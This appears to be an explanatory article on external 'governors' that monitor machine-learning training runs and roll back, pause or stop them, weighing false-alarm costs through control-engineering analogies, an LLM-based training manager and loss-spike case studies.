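# Governors for learning systems: when an external monitor should throttle an optimiser, and what false alarms cost

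## What is a governor for a learning system?

A governor is a device that measures a machine's speed and adjusts its supply of power to keep the speed near a chosen value. The best-known example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines from 1788. The engine's shaft turns a vertical spindle carrying two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The governor only measures the speed and moves the valve, while the steam drives the machinery.

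In machine learning, a governor is a supervisory layer that observes a learning system from outside and slows, reverses or stops its optimisation when a monitor raises an alarm. The supervised system, such as a neural network together with the algorithm that updates it, is called the learner. Throttling is any reduction the governor imposes, from smaller steps to a full stop. Monitors sometimes raise false alarms when the learner is doing fine, and acting on them wastes time and computation, so a designer must decide how much waste to tolerate.

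James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) analysed what such devices can and cannot hold steady. Suppose a device cuts the driving power by F(v − V), where v is the actual speed, V the intended speed and F the strength of the correction. With driving power P and resistance R, the engine settles at v = V + (P − R)/F, so it runs too fast whenever P exceeds R. Maxwell called such a device a moderator. He reserved "governor" for devices whose correction keeps growing until the speed returns to V, and he noted that too strong a correction makes the machine jerk back and forth. The James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015) points out that Watt's device is strictly a moderator by Maxwell's definition.

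Machine-learning researchers use the word "governor" more loosely than Maxwell did. Many governors for learning systems do nothing until a measurement crosses a threshold, like the governor on a lift, which stops the car only if it exceeds a set speed. A learning system is also harder to govern than a steam engine, because the engine's owner knows what speed it should run at, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a healthy training run will look like at its 40,000th step.

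### The loop that the governor supervises

Training a neural network means repeating one short loop many thousands of times. The model is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a beginner's tutorial for a widely used software library, trains a small model of about 670,000 parameters to recognise items of clothing in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each turn of the loop goes as follows:

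1. The model makes guesses about a batch of 64 images.
2. A loss function compares the guesses with the correct labels and returns one number, the loss, which is larger the worse the guesses are.
3. The software computes the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly.
4. The optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

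In the simplest optimiser, the last step is θ_new = θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The tutorial uses η = 0.001. One pass through its 60,000 training images takes 938 updates, and accuracy on separate test images rises from 43.1% after the first pass to 70.3% after the tenth. A smaller learning rate slows learning, but a large one can make the model behave unpredictably during training.

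Many optimisers also keep information from one update to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume, therefore needs the optimiser's internal state as well as the parameters, according to *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018). It may also record how far the run had got and its latest loss. The file is often two to three times the size of the model alone, which is one reason not to save one after every update.

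None of the four steps tests whether the run as a whole is going well. The tutorial's code prints the loss every 100 batches, and a person has to read the numbers and react. A governor automates the reading, the reaction or both.

### Measurement, decision rule, interventions

A governor has three parts: a measurement, a rule that turns the measurement into a decision, and a set of interventions that the designer permits. On a steam engine, these are the spinning balls, the linkage and the valve.

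Barak Or's 2026 preprint, *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, gives a simple example of a governor for training. The optimiser proposes an update. Before accepting it, the controller measures the model's average loss on 16 fixed examples that are not used in training, and subtracts a running average of earlier accepted measurements. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the controller accepts the update. Otherwise it restores the last accepted state, including the optimiser's memory. It never computes an update itself. Or's experiments use small models and deliberately injected failures, so they show that this method can work, but not how often ordinary training would need it.

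An alarm and an intervention are separate events, even when the software intervenes after every alarm. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) write in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* that "alarms are not actions." They study deployed models, where a warning that the incoming data have changed does not settle whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or go back to an older version.

The vocabulary is not settled either. Or's term is "runtime stability controller". *SOLAR*, a system for training large language models (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a "Circuit-Breaker" that does a similar job. The word "governor" is more common in work on agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. Ziegler (2026), in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, uses "governor" for a monitor that inspects an agent's trajectory, emits a signal and can warn the agent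 or block its next action. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) also calls a layer that intervenes in agents' tasks a Governor. Both governors control a task in progress, so the harm from a needless intervention is a delayed or failed task instead of lost training.

Limits built into the optimiser are different from governors. Gradient clipping, a standard example, multiplies the gradient g by min(1, c/‖g‖), which shrinks it to length c if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a ceiling c and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rule applies at every step, in healthy and failing runs alike, and doesn't test whether anything has gone wrong. It can therefore shrink a harmless gradient or let a damaging one through. In Or's classification, clipping is preventive. It lowers the chance of a destructive update but cannot repair the parameters after one. One clear advantage of clipping is that it cannot raise false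 alarms, since it has no alarm.

SOLAR contains both kinds of mechanism. A learned scheduler adjusts the learning rates at every step, within fixed bounds. The circuit-breaker acts only when the loss exceeds a set multiple of its running average. Only the circuit-breaker is a governor in the sense used here.

### The interventions, from mild to severe

An imagined training run makes the costs easier to compare. It lasts 100,000 updates and saves a checkpoint every 1,000, and its governor takes a measurement every 100. The governor could have up to five interventions available, listed here from the least severe to the most:

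1. Lower the learning rate. Training continues in smaller steps. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) does this when a signal computed from the network's internal representations rises above a threshold, which is the median of the signal's past values plus a multiple of their typical spread. The signal has to stay high for several passes through the data before the rate changes, and a cooldown then blocks further changes for a few more. If the cut was unnecessary, the run learns more slowly than it could have. This is easy to overlook: Shang and colleagues warn that a poor choice of rate can degrade progress over a long stretch without any visible failure.
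2. Reject one update. The governor discards the proposed change and keeps the parameters and the optimiser's memory as they were. An unnecessary rejection wastes the computation for one batch, or one part in 100,000 of the imagined run. Only a long series of them adds up to much.
3. Roll back. The governor restores an earlier saved state. In Or's controller this is the same as rejecting an update, because the controller refreshes its saved state after every update it accepts. With checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, a rollback throws away about 500 updates on average, and if they were healthy the run has to repeat work that needed no repeating. SOLAR's circuit-breaker works at this level: it sends an abort signal, and the surrounding training program restores the model and optimiser from the latest safe checkpoint.
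4. Pause. Updates cease while a person or a slower test investigates, and the learner's state stays intact. An unnecessary pause loses no learning, but reserved hardware stands idle and the finishing date slips.
5. Stop. The run ends. If the alarm was false, the developer loses whatever the remaining updates would have added. A good checkpoint limits the loss, since someone can restart from it later, but only if someone realises that the alarm was false.

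The order follows how much optimisation each intervention takes away, which does not always match how far it sets training back. A ten-minute pause can set training back less than a rollback that discards a day's work, and a needless cut in the learning rate that nobody reverses for a month may set it back more than either.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which deals with alarms in business processes such as benefit payments, separates the "cost of intervention", incurred whenever the action is taken, from the "cost of compensation", the further harm when the action turns out to have been unnecessary. In a rollback, the time spent reloading the checkpoint is a cost of intervention, whether or not the alarm was right. The healthy updates that the run must repeat after a false alarm are a cost of compensation. The model also includes a term for how well the action works, because an intervention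 against a real failure can still fail to help. Statistical guarantees for monitors need not cover that term. *Learn then Bet* (2026), on monitors for agents, controls how often the system intervenes wrongly and how often it detects trouble, but leaves the effect of the chosen action to the application.

### Four outcomes of an alarm system

At each measurement the learner is either failing or not, and the governor either raises an alarm or does not. In an imagined run of 1,000 measurements, the learner is failing at four, and the governor responds to every alarm with a rollback.

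| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is failing | Correct alarm (3): the rollback removes the damage | Missed failure (1): the damage goes on accumulating |
| Learner would have done acceptably if left alone | False alarm (10): the run repeats about 500 healthy updates each time | Correct silence (986): training continues |

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy measurements that trigger an alarm, here 10 out of 996, or about 1%. Yet those 10 false alarms make up most of the monitor's 13 alarms. Reporting only one of these figures can give readers the wrong impression of the monitor.

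The table leaves out timing. A correct alarm may still arrive late. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. If a failure begins at update 40,700 and the alarm comes at 41,200, the checkpoint saved at 41,000 already contains the damage. The governor then has to go back to the checkpoint at 40,000 and discard 700 healthy updates along with the bad ones.

Sorting alarms into true and false is also harder than the table makes it look. An alarm is false if the learner would have done acceptably when left alone, but once the governor has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened. *Your Agent Has a Genome* estimates this for each intervention by having its Governor look up how often past tasks with similar features succeeded when it did not intervene. The estimate is reasonable as long as the past tasks are comparable.

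A designer can usually reduce missed failures by making the monitor more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which language models check finished work rather than monitor training. Showing the checking model a detailed record of how the work was done cut its miss rate from 1.4% to zero and raised its false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that removes 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. The detailed record is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

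### Abort budgets and intervention budgets

An abort budget is the number of unnecessary interventions, or the total loss from them, that a designer agrees to accept over a stated period. For the imagined run, the budget per 100,000 updates might be ten unnecessary rollbacks or 5,000 needlessly repeated updates. These two limits are equivalent only on average, since ten rollbacks that each fall just before a checkpoint would repeat almost 10,000 updates.

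The term is not standardised, and the closest existing terms do not all refer to the same quantity. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for language-model agents, a "false-alarm budget" is a ceiling α on the false-alarm rate, and the designer picks the threshold that catches the most real failures without exceeding it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), on industrial plants, also treats the budget as a ceiling on a rate, but cautions that a detector that decides less often raises fewer alarms at the same rate. In the imagined run, a 1% rate gives about ten false alarms if the monitor measures every 100 updates, and about a thousand if it measures at every update.

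Financial forecasting offers a closer match. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) sets its budget at 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security per trading year. At these budgets, with thresholds chosen on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, one of its models produced 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64 false alerts a year and caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of the events. This budget covers a stated period, as an abort budget should, but it counts every false alert equally, however much harm each one does. When that harm is large, a conventional limit on the false-alarm rate can be far too high. For one robot controller in *RESCUE* (2026), the tolerable rate was about 1%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

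An intervention budget caps all interventions, needed or not. Lamaakal and colleagues impose limits of this sort on models in service: a fixed total of labels the system may request, and cooldown periods before it can retrain or roll back again. Such a cap is easy to enforce because the governor only has to count its own actions, whereas an abort budget requires someone to judge afterwards which interventions were unnecessary. However, false alarms also count towards the cap. If the imagined run permits ten rollbacks and false alarms have used all ten by update 70,000, the governor cannot roll back after a real failure at update 80,000.

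## Which decisions belong to the learner and which to the governor?

An intervention budget limits how often a governor may act, but a designer must also decide what the governor may do when it acts. Control engineers faced this choice long before anyone trained large neural networks, and three of their designs give the supervisor different powers. A reference governor can moderate a command, a Simplex architecture can take control, and a supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's theory can only forbid actions.

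### Three designs from control engineering

A reference governor adjusts the command given to a controller that already works. Take an oven whose controller holds whatever temperature the user sets. The oven stands at 150 °C and the user asks for 250 °C, but so large a jump would push the heating element past its current limit. The reference governor passes on a smaller step. In the rule given in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024), the command applied at time n is

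v_n = v_{n−1} + κ(r_n − v_{n−1}),

where r_n is the desired command, v_{n−1} is the previous one, and κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted behaviour within every limit. With κ = 0.3, the oven's controller receives 180 °C. The governor then repeats the calculation, and under suitable conditions the applied command eventually reaches the desired one.

*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that the prediction assumes the new command stays constant from then on. Setting κ to 0 keeps the old command, which is always allowed if the system started in a safe state and the model behind the prediction is right. The governor does not change the controller, so engineers can add it to an existing machine. A broader version, in *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020), can also change the controller's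 internal state.

The nearest equivalent in training would be a governor that screens requests to change settings. A developer might ask to triple the learning rate and be allowed only to double it. But nobody has a model that predicts a training run as well as an engineer can predict how an oven will behave, and keeping the old setting is not always safe.

A Simplex architecture pairs a controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, perhaps because it is a neural network, with a simple, trustworthy one. A monitor watches the machine, and a switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use a car heading for a wall to explain when the switch has to happen. The car may be going too fast to stop well before it hits the wall. If its brakes slow it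 at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. With a = 8 m/s² and 25 metres to go, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, so the switch has to apply the brakes before the car exceeds that speed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires the simple controller only to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, not to do everything the learner does. The simple controller may therefore perform worse, so switching to it needlessly can reduce performance.

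The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works this way, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers left the pilot in charge for as long as they could. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their responses, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. A learner should not be able to do either, since its governor may be there in case the learner's objective is wrong.

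A training run is easier to protect than an aircraft in that a governor can always pause it. A neural network's parameters stay put when updates stop, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. The exception is a robot that learns while it moves, because freezing its parameters does not stop its arm. But a training run is also harder to protect, because no formula like v² ≤ 2ad gives the last moment at which a governor can act and still save the run.

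Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed in the 1980s, treats a machine as a source of events. The supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a job, but not others, such as a breakdown, and it cannot make any event happen. It can therefore enforce a set of permitted histories only if the set is controllable, which means that whenever an event the supervisor cannot disable could follow a permitted history, the resulting history is also permitted. In practice, the supervisor has to disable events early, before the machine reaches a point where an event that cannot be disabled would cause trouble.

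Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, show that a supervisor can allow a small factory to do more if it can force some events as well as forbid them. The factory has two machines in line, with room for one part between them. If the first machine starts a new part while another is waiting in that space, it may finish at any moment and have nowhere to put the new part. A supervisor that can only forbid events must therefore keep the first machine idle while a part is waiting. Reniers and Cai assume that a forced event always happens before any unforced one, so a supervisor that can also force events can let the first machine start and, if necessary, order the second to start or undergo repair in time.

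Forcing events is harder when the supervisor sees only part of what happens. A supervisor that can only forbid events can handle two histories it can't tell apart by blocking every event that would be unsafe after either. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) shows that forcing decisions can't be combined this simply, partly because forcing one event also prevents others.

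During training, a governor that can roll back changes may let the learner try risky learning rates. If it can only refuse new settings, it has to rule those rates out from the start. But the governor has only a few measurements of the learner, and the same problem can call for opposite corrections. For example, a robot that rarely completes its task may be too reckless or too cautious.

### How the AI Training Manager divides the work

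Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, put a language model in the supervisor's position. It can change the settings of a training run while the run continues, but only those on a list that the experimenter draws up beforehand. The ordinary optimiser still computes every update, and the manager cannot touch the parameters, the model's architecture or the training code. Each decision goes through five steps:

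1. Telemetry. The training program sends a structured summary of the run, with its current settings, losses and recent evaluations. The summary also lists the manager's earlier decisions and what followed each of them.
2. Assessment. A language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether anything should change. It may always choose no action. If it does act, it records the effect it expects and the measurements that should show it.
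3. Compilation. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, turns the decision into a machine-readable instruction. It receives no telemetry, and its prompt tells it not to diagnose the run again.
4. Verification. An ordinary program with fixed rules checks the instruction. Each setting has an absolute range and a limit on how far it may move in one decision. Suppose that a setting may range from 0 to 0.3 and move by 0.05 at a time. Going from 0 to 0.2 then takes four decisions, although 0.2 is well inside the range. An invalid instruction gets one retry and then counts as no action.
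5. Application. Training continues while the language models work, and the new settings take effect at the next suitable break. If the answer arrives too late, the program discards it.

In one of the two experiments, the manager could also roll back after a sustained drop in performance. The rollback left the current settings in place, because the old ones might have caused the drop. The manager used this option only once in six runs.

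Control engineering has a precedent for letting an unverified component make proposals and then checking them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that even the backup controller in a Simplex system needs no advance verification, as long as the system checks its output during operation. Their check tests whether the proposed behaviour is safe, whereas Rao and Advani's verifier tests only whether an instruction is within the limits. Rao and Advani state that it does not judge whether the diagnosis is right or the change will help. The manager's default of doing nothing is also weaker than a reference governor's default, because it can let a failing run get worse.

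One group of settings on the list lets a governor influence what the learner should learn as well as how it trains. In the robot experiment, the manager could change the penalty for collisions and the bonus for success. Both are part of the proxy objective, the score that the learner optimises in place of what its designers want. Rao and Advani kept the tests' definition of success fixed, so the manager could not improve its results by changing that definition. A designer who wants a governor only to keep training stable should leave such settings off the list.

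### What the two experiments measured

In the first experiment, a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. It had 20,000 stories in the healthy condition and only 2,000 in the stressed condition, where it largely memorised them. Its loss on those 2,000 stories fell to 0.118, while its validation loss, measured on stories it had not seen, first improved and then rose sharply. The manager responded mainly by lowering the learning rate and strengthening two standard protections against memorising, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

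The second experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a learner for good results, to train a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Rao and Advani made a healthy set-up worse in two opposite ways. The aggressive version had ten times the healthy learning rate and a weak collision penalty. The conservative version had a tenth of the healthy rate and a penalty five times as large. The manager cut the learning rate and raised the collision penalty in the aggressive runs, and raised the learning rate in the conservative ones. Its instructions were the same in both cases, so it evidently used the telemetry to distinguish the two failures.

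Each condition had three runs with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation. Safe success is the share of test attempts in which the arm reached the target without a collision.

| Experiment and measure | Stressed, no manager | Stressed, with manager | Healthy, no manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories: validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 ± 0.331 | 0.900 ± 0.096 | 0.663 ± 0.095 |
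| Aggressive arm: safe success | 0.121 ± 0.019 | 0.764 ± 0.037 | 0.695 ± 0.037 |
| Conservative arm: safe success | 0.413 ± 0.036 | 0.705 ± 0.021 | 0.695 ± 0.037 |

These are large improvements, but Rao and Advani never put a healthy run under the manager in either experiment. Their results show what the manager can do for a failing run, but not how much harm needless intervention does. In the arm experiment, the managed aggressive runs ended above the healthy baseline, so the healthy settings were probably not the best available. The manager might have improved the healthy runs too, or it might equally have disturbed them.

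The number of interventions doesn't show whether they were needed. On TinyStories, the manager answered 57 requests with 9 changes, 46 decisions not to act and 2 invalid responses. All of those runs had the same fault, so the figures don't show how the manager behaves when nothing is wrong. In the arm experiment, it changed settings on 86 of 144 occasions. Rao and Advani compared the effects it expected from those 86 changes with what happened next, and 64 of the predictions were fully correct. This is evidence that the manager can predict the effect of a change, but not that the run needed the change.

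A governor may help less when it intervenes too often. Rao and Advani repeated the aggressive arm experiment once, withholding the record of earlier decisions from the manager. The manager then intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 in the ordinary runs. It kept reducing exploration and raising the collision penalty before earlier changes had had time to work. Safe success ended at 0.656 instead of 0.764. With only one run, the drop could be bad luck. The result is also still far better than the 0.121 that the arm reached with no manager, so even an overactive governor may be worth having when a run is failing badly.

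Rao and Advani acknowledge that they chose the failures deliberately, and that ordinary early stopping, which keeps the version of the model saved before its validation loss started to rise, could also have reduced the damage on TinyStories. They expect a hand-written rule to be simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable than a language model when the failure and its remedy are known in advance. They see more promise for a language model in long runs with many interacting settings, which they have not yet tested.

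### Who applies a change, and when

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the power to request a change from the power to carry it out. The developer registers the settings others may change, with their permitted ranges, and the actions others may request, such as running an evaluation, saving a checkpoint, pausing or stopping. People, scripts and language models send requests to the same queue. The training loop processes the queue only at control points the developer has placed in the code. There it checks each request, applies or rejects it, and records the result before the next update.

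Suppose a researcher wants to lower a learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The request can arrive at any time, but the optimiser keeps the old rate until the training loop reaches a control point, so that the rate doesn't change halfway through an update. The developer's code sets the timing because it can determine better than an outside controller when a change is technically safe. Whoever requested the change still decides whether it is wise.

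The AI Training Manager rejects an instruction that breaks a limit, while Interactive Training 2 changes an out-of-range number to the nearest permitted value. Changing the number is convenient when a request is slightly off, but riskier than rejecting it when the controller is badly wrong. If a faulty controller requests a learning rate a thousand times too high, Interactive Training 2 will set the highest permitted rate, whereas rejecting the request would leave the rate unchanged.

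Interactive Training 2 pauses the training loop while a language model responds, which leaves hardware idle but ensures that the run hasn't changed when the answer arrives. The AI Training Manager lets training continue, so when the answer arrives, its program has to check again that the action is still allowed.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their system on five training tasks, with GPT-5.5 as an optional controller. They say the scores are not controlled comparisons. Each round started with a new model, and the language model chose the starting settings after reading notes on earlier rounds. On the Countdown task, the score rose from 0.154 to 0.208 and then 0.232 over three rounds, but better starting settings could account for the gain as easily as changes made during training. The system's journal may be more useful than the scores, because it records who requested each action, what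 happened to the request and how the run was going at the time, and anyone who keeps an abort budget needs such a record.

### A governor that weighs progress against cost

The "compute governor" that Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, propose has a different purpose. It is there to prevent waste, and a run can be wasteful without being unstable. Its main measurement is the gain per unit of compute,

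G = −ΔL/ΔC,

where ΔL is the change in the loss and ΔC is the number of calculations spent on it. The governor compares G with a threshold that depends on how much of the budget remains. It then continues, reallocates or stops. Reallocating means changing how the run spends its computation, for instance by choosing new training examples or updating a different group of parameters.

Suppose the threshold is a fall in loss of 0.01 for every 10¹⁸ calculations. The governor lets the run continue while the rate is 0.02. When the rate drops to 0.004, the governor estimates what each alternative would achieve. If it estimates 0.012 for a new set of examples, it switches the run to that set. If its estimate for the best alternative is only 0.006, it stops the run.

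Evaluating the alternatives takes computation. Schmidt and colleagues report that two sophisticated methods for choosing training examples save more computation than they use only when the model being trained is roughly five or ten times the size of the model choosing the examples. A governor that often searches for better data could therefore use up the computation it was meant to save.

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked scenario but do not test it experimentally. As they describe it, the governor would be a poor safeguard against instability. If a bad update makes the loss jump, G turns negative and the governor will reallocate or stop, but none of its three actions is a rollback, so it cannot undo the damage. It could also stop a healthy run too early, since loss curves sometimes flatten before they improve again.

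### How narrow should the governor's authority be?

Rao and Advani's main argument for narrow authority is that it limits the harm from a wrong judgement. If the manager misreads the telemetry, it can change only a few settings by a limited amount, and engineers can see what it did in the log. Hobbs and colleagues, drawing on machines in operation, add that a safety mechanism separate from the main controller is easier to verify, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification each time they improve the controller. This would be very useful in machine learning, where models change constantly. But the argument only partly carries over, because the safe range for a setting such as the learning rate may change with the model.

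Limits on each action do not limit the combined effect of many actions. In the run without a record of earlier decisions, the manager had the same ranges and step limits as before, but it still intervened 24 times out of 24. A designer who relies on narrow authority also needs a cooldown or an intervention budget.

The main argument against a narrow governor is that its list of permitted changes may leave out the remedy. Rao and Advani concede that their manager has this limitation, and their TinyStories experiment is an example. The model was failing because it had only a tenth as many stories as the healthy runs. The manager could adjust the learning rate, the protections against memorising and the weight of a secondary task, but it could not add stories. It brought the validation loss down to 0.900, still well above the 0.663 of the healthy runs, though better choices from the list might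 have closed some of that gap.

Step limits can also make the right remedy too slow. If a learning rate is ten times too high and each decision can at most halve it, the governor needs four decisions to correct it. With one decision every 500 updates, the fourth comes 1,500 updates after the first. Such a limit suits slow problems like memorising, but a run that collapses within a few dozen updates needs a quicker mechanism, such as a rule that accepts or rejects each update.

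A sensible compromise is to give the governor more authority over actions that are easier to reverse. Saving a checkpoint or pausing leaves the learner's state intact, so the governor can have wide freedom to do either. Changes to the learning rate are harder to undo once the learner has trained with them, which justifies ranges and step limits. Changes to the objective or the training data should need human approval. Interactive Training 2 already supports part of this, since it lets a developer hide dangerous actions from a language model. Zhang and colleagues recommend human approval when the stakes are high.

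This arrangement also partly solves the problem of the missing remedy. A governor with no useful remedy on its list can pause the run and alert someone who has more options. This works only if someone is available to respond, and each false alarm takes up that person's time.

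## How does a governor catch and undo a bad training update?

A governor can save a training run that collapses within a few dozen updates only if it has a measurement that shows the damage quickly and a copy of the learner from before the damage began. In 2022 engineers still detected the damage and restored the copy by hand. Several recent training runs have automated at least part of this process.

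### Loss spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a training loss that is otherwise falling. Usually the loss comes back down. If it keeps rising, or settles at a much higher level, the run has diverged.

A model with a single parameter shows how this can happen. Let the loss be L = λθ²/2, a bowl with its lowest point at θ = 0, where the curvature λ sets how steep the sides are. The gradient is λθ, so each update gives

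θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

With a learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature λ = 5, each update halves the parameter. With λ = 25, each update multiplies the parameter by −1.5, so it lands higher on the other side of the bowl. The loss grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η. In a neural network the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a run can exceed this limit for a few updates and then recover.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, makes the limit harder to stay within. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so steps get longer after a stretch of small gradients. In an experiment from *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a language model of about 10 million parameters had seven loss spikes. Before each one, the running average for some parameters had been shrinking by about 0.1% per update,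 the rate at which Adam discounts old gradients. Steps lengthened until they were too long for the curvature. Sustained periods above the limit matched all seven spikes, although the randomness of the batches made their exact timing hard to predict.

Other spikes come from the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the language model's training to text with almost no variety, such as one word fragment repeated from beginning to end.

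For a governor, the duration of a spike matters more than its cause. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few updates and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's test results close to random guessing. A governor should leave narrow spikes alone, but the two kinds look much the same at the first high reading. Waiting to tell them apart reduces false alarms but delays the detection of wide spikes.

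### From manual rewinds to automatic restarts

The best-known manual rewinds come from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes. They went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The engineers training OPT, Meta's 2022 model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. Ling's developers automated similar steps. When their system detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the batch's data to the pool for later use. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate.

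The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) records spikes and rollbacks in unusual detail for six open language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 updates, with a checkpoint about every 250 updates. A monitor checks the recent training loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten updates in a row and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them, the monitor restores the last checkpoint from before the trouble began. A more sensitive test, which uses five updates and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies the engineers.

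These thresholds are fixed numbers, so they suit only one level of loss. Near the end of the first training phase, the loss averaged 0.88. The team then changed the data, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 updates and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase. With these thresholds, healthy updates in the second phase would routinely have met the first condition, and one noisy reading above 1.2 could have caused a rollback. The team warns that engineers must retune the thresholds when the loss shifts.

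To count spikes afterwards, the team used a measure that adapts to the run:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where m is the median loss over a recent window covering 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three updates. The table separates spikes in the history that led to the final model from those on branches that the team abandoned. It counts only rollbacks of more than 250 updates, because shorter ones merely return to the latest checkpoint.

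| Model | Updates | Spikes kept | Spikes abandoned | Rollbacks | Longest rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |

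The largest model's 40 rollbacks discarded at least 10,000 updates, more than 2% of the run. Of the 40, 35 followed a spike, but nobody knows how many of those were necessary, because the team stopped training the branches it abandoned. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes and only one long rollback, yet its loss curve closely matched those of three other models in the family. A more sensitive governor that rolled back after every spike would have interrupted that run more than 200 times, probably with little benefit.

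Rolling back to a recent checkpoint does not always work. Near update 199,555 of the first phase, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached update 199,538, five spiked there. Only a rollback to 196,000 got the run past this point. The run had more trouble near update 200,520 and resumed from the checkpoint at 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to 200,000 solved the problem. If each failed attempt ran for 15 minutes before the monitor detected the failure, forty of them took ten hours.

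The team deliberately sets no limit on such repeats, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures that the checkpoint is bad and that someone must decide how far back to go. A simple counter could alert the engineer after the third failure and save most of those hours.

The repeated spikes suggest that the checkpoint already contained the fault. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a model of 162 million parameters. The experiment skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored an earlier state of the optimiser. The loss still spiked, so the batches were probably not the root cause. Skipping batches in PaLM may therefore have worked partly because the engineers also went back 100 updates.

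### Or's controller, line by line

The K2 Team's monitor looks for damage after it has entered the run. Or's controller tests each update before accepting it, so it never has to discard more than one. Before training starts, it measures the model's average loss y on its probe set of 16 fixed examples. This becomes the reference, ŷ. The controller also saves a copy of the parameters θ and the optimiser's memory ω as the safe state. Each turn of the loop then has four steps:

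1. The optimiser uses the current batch to compute an update, which gives proposed parameters θ_prop and a proposed memory ω_prop.
2. The controller measures the probe loss with the proposed parameters and subtracts the reference: v = y(θ_prop) − ŷ.
3. If v is at most ε, the tolerance that the designer has chosen, the controller accepts both proposals and saves them as the new safe state. It then moves the reference a fraction α of the way towards the new measurement: ŷ_new = (1 − α)ŷ + αy(θ_prop).
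4. If v is greater than ε, the controller restores θ and ω from the safe state and leaves the reference unchanged.

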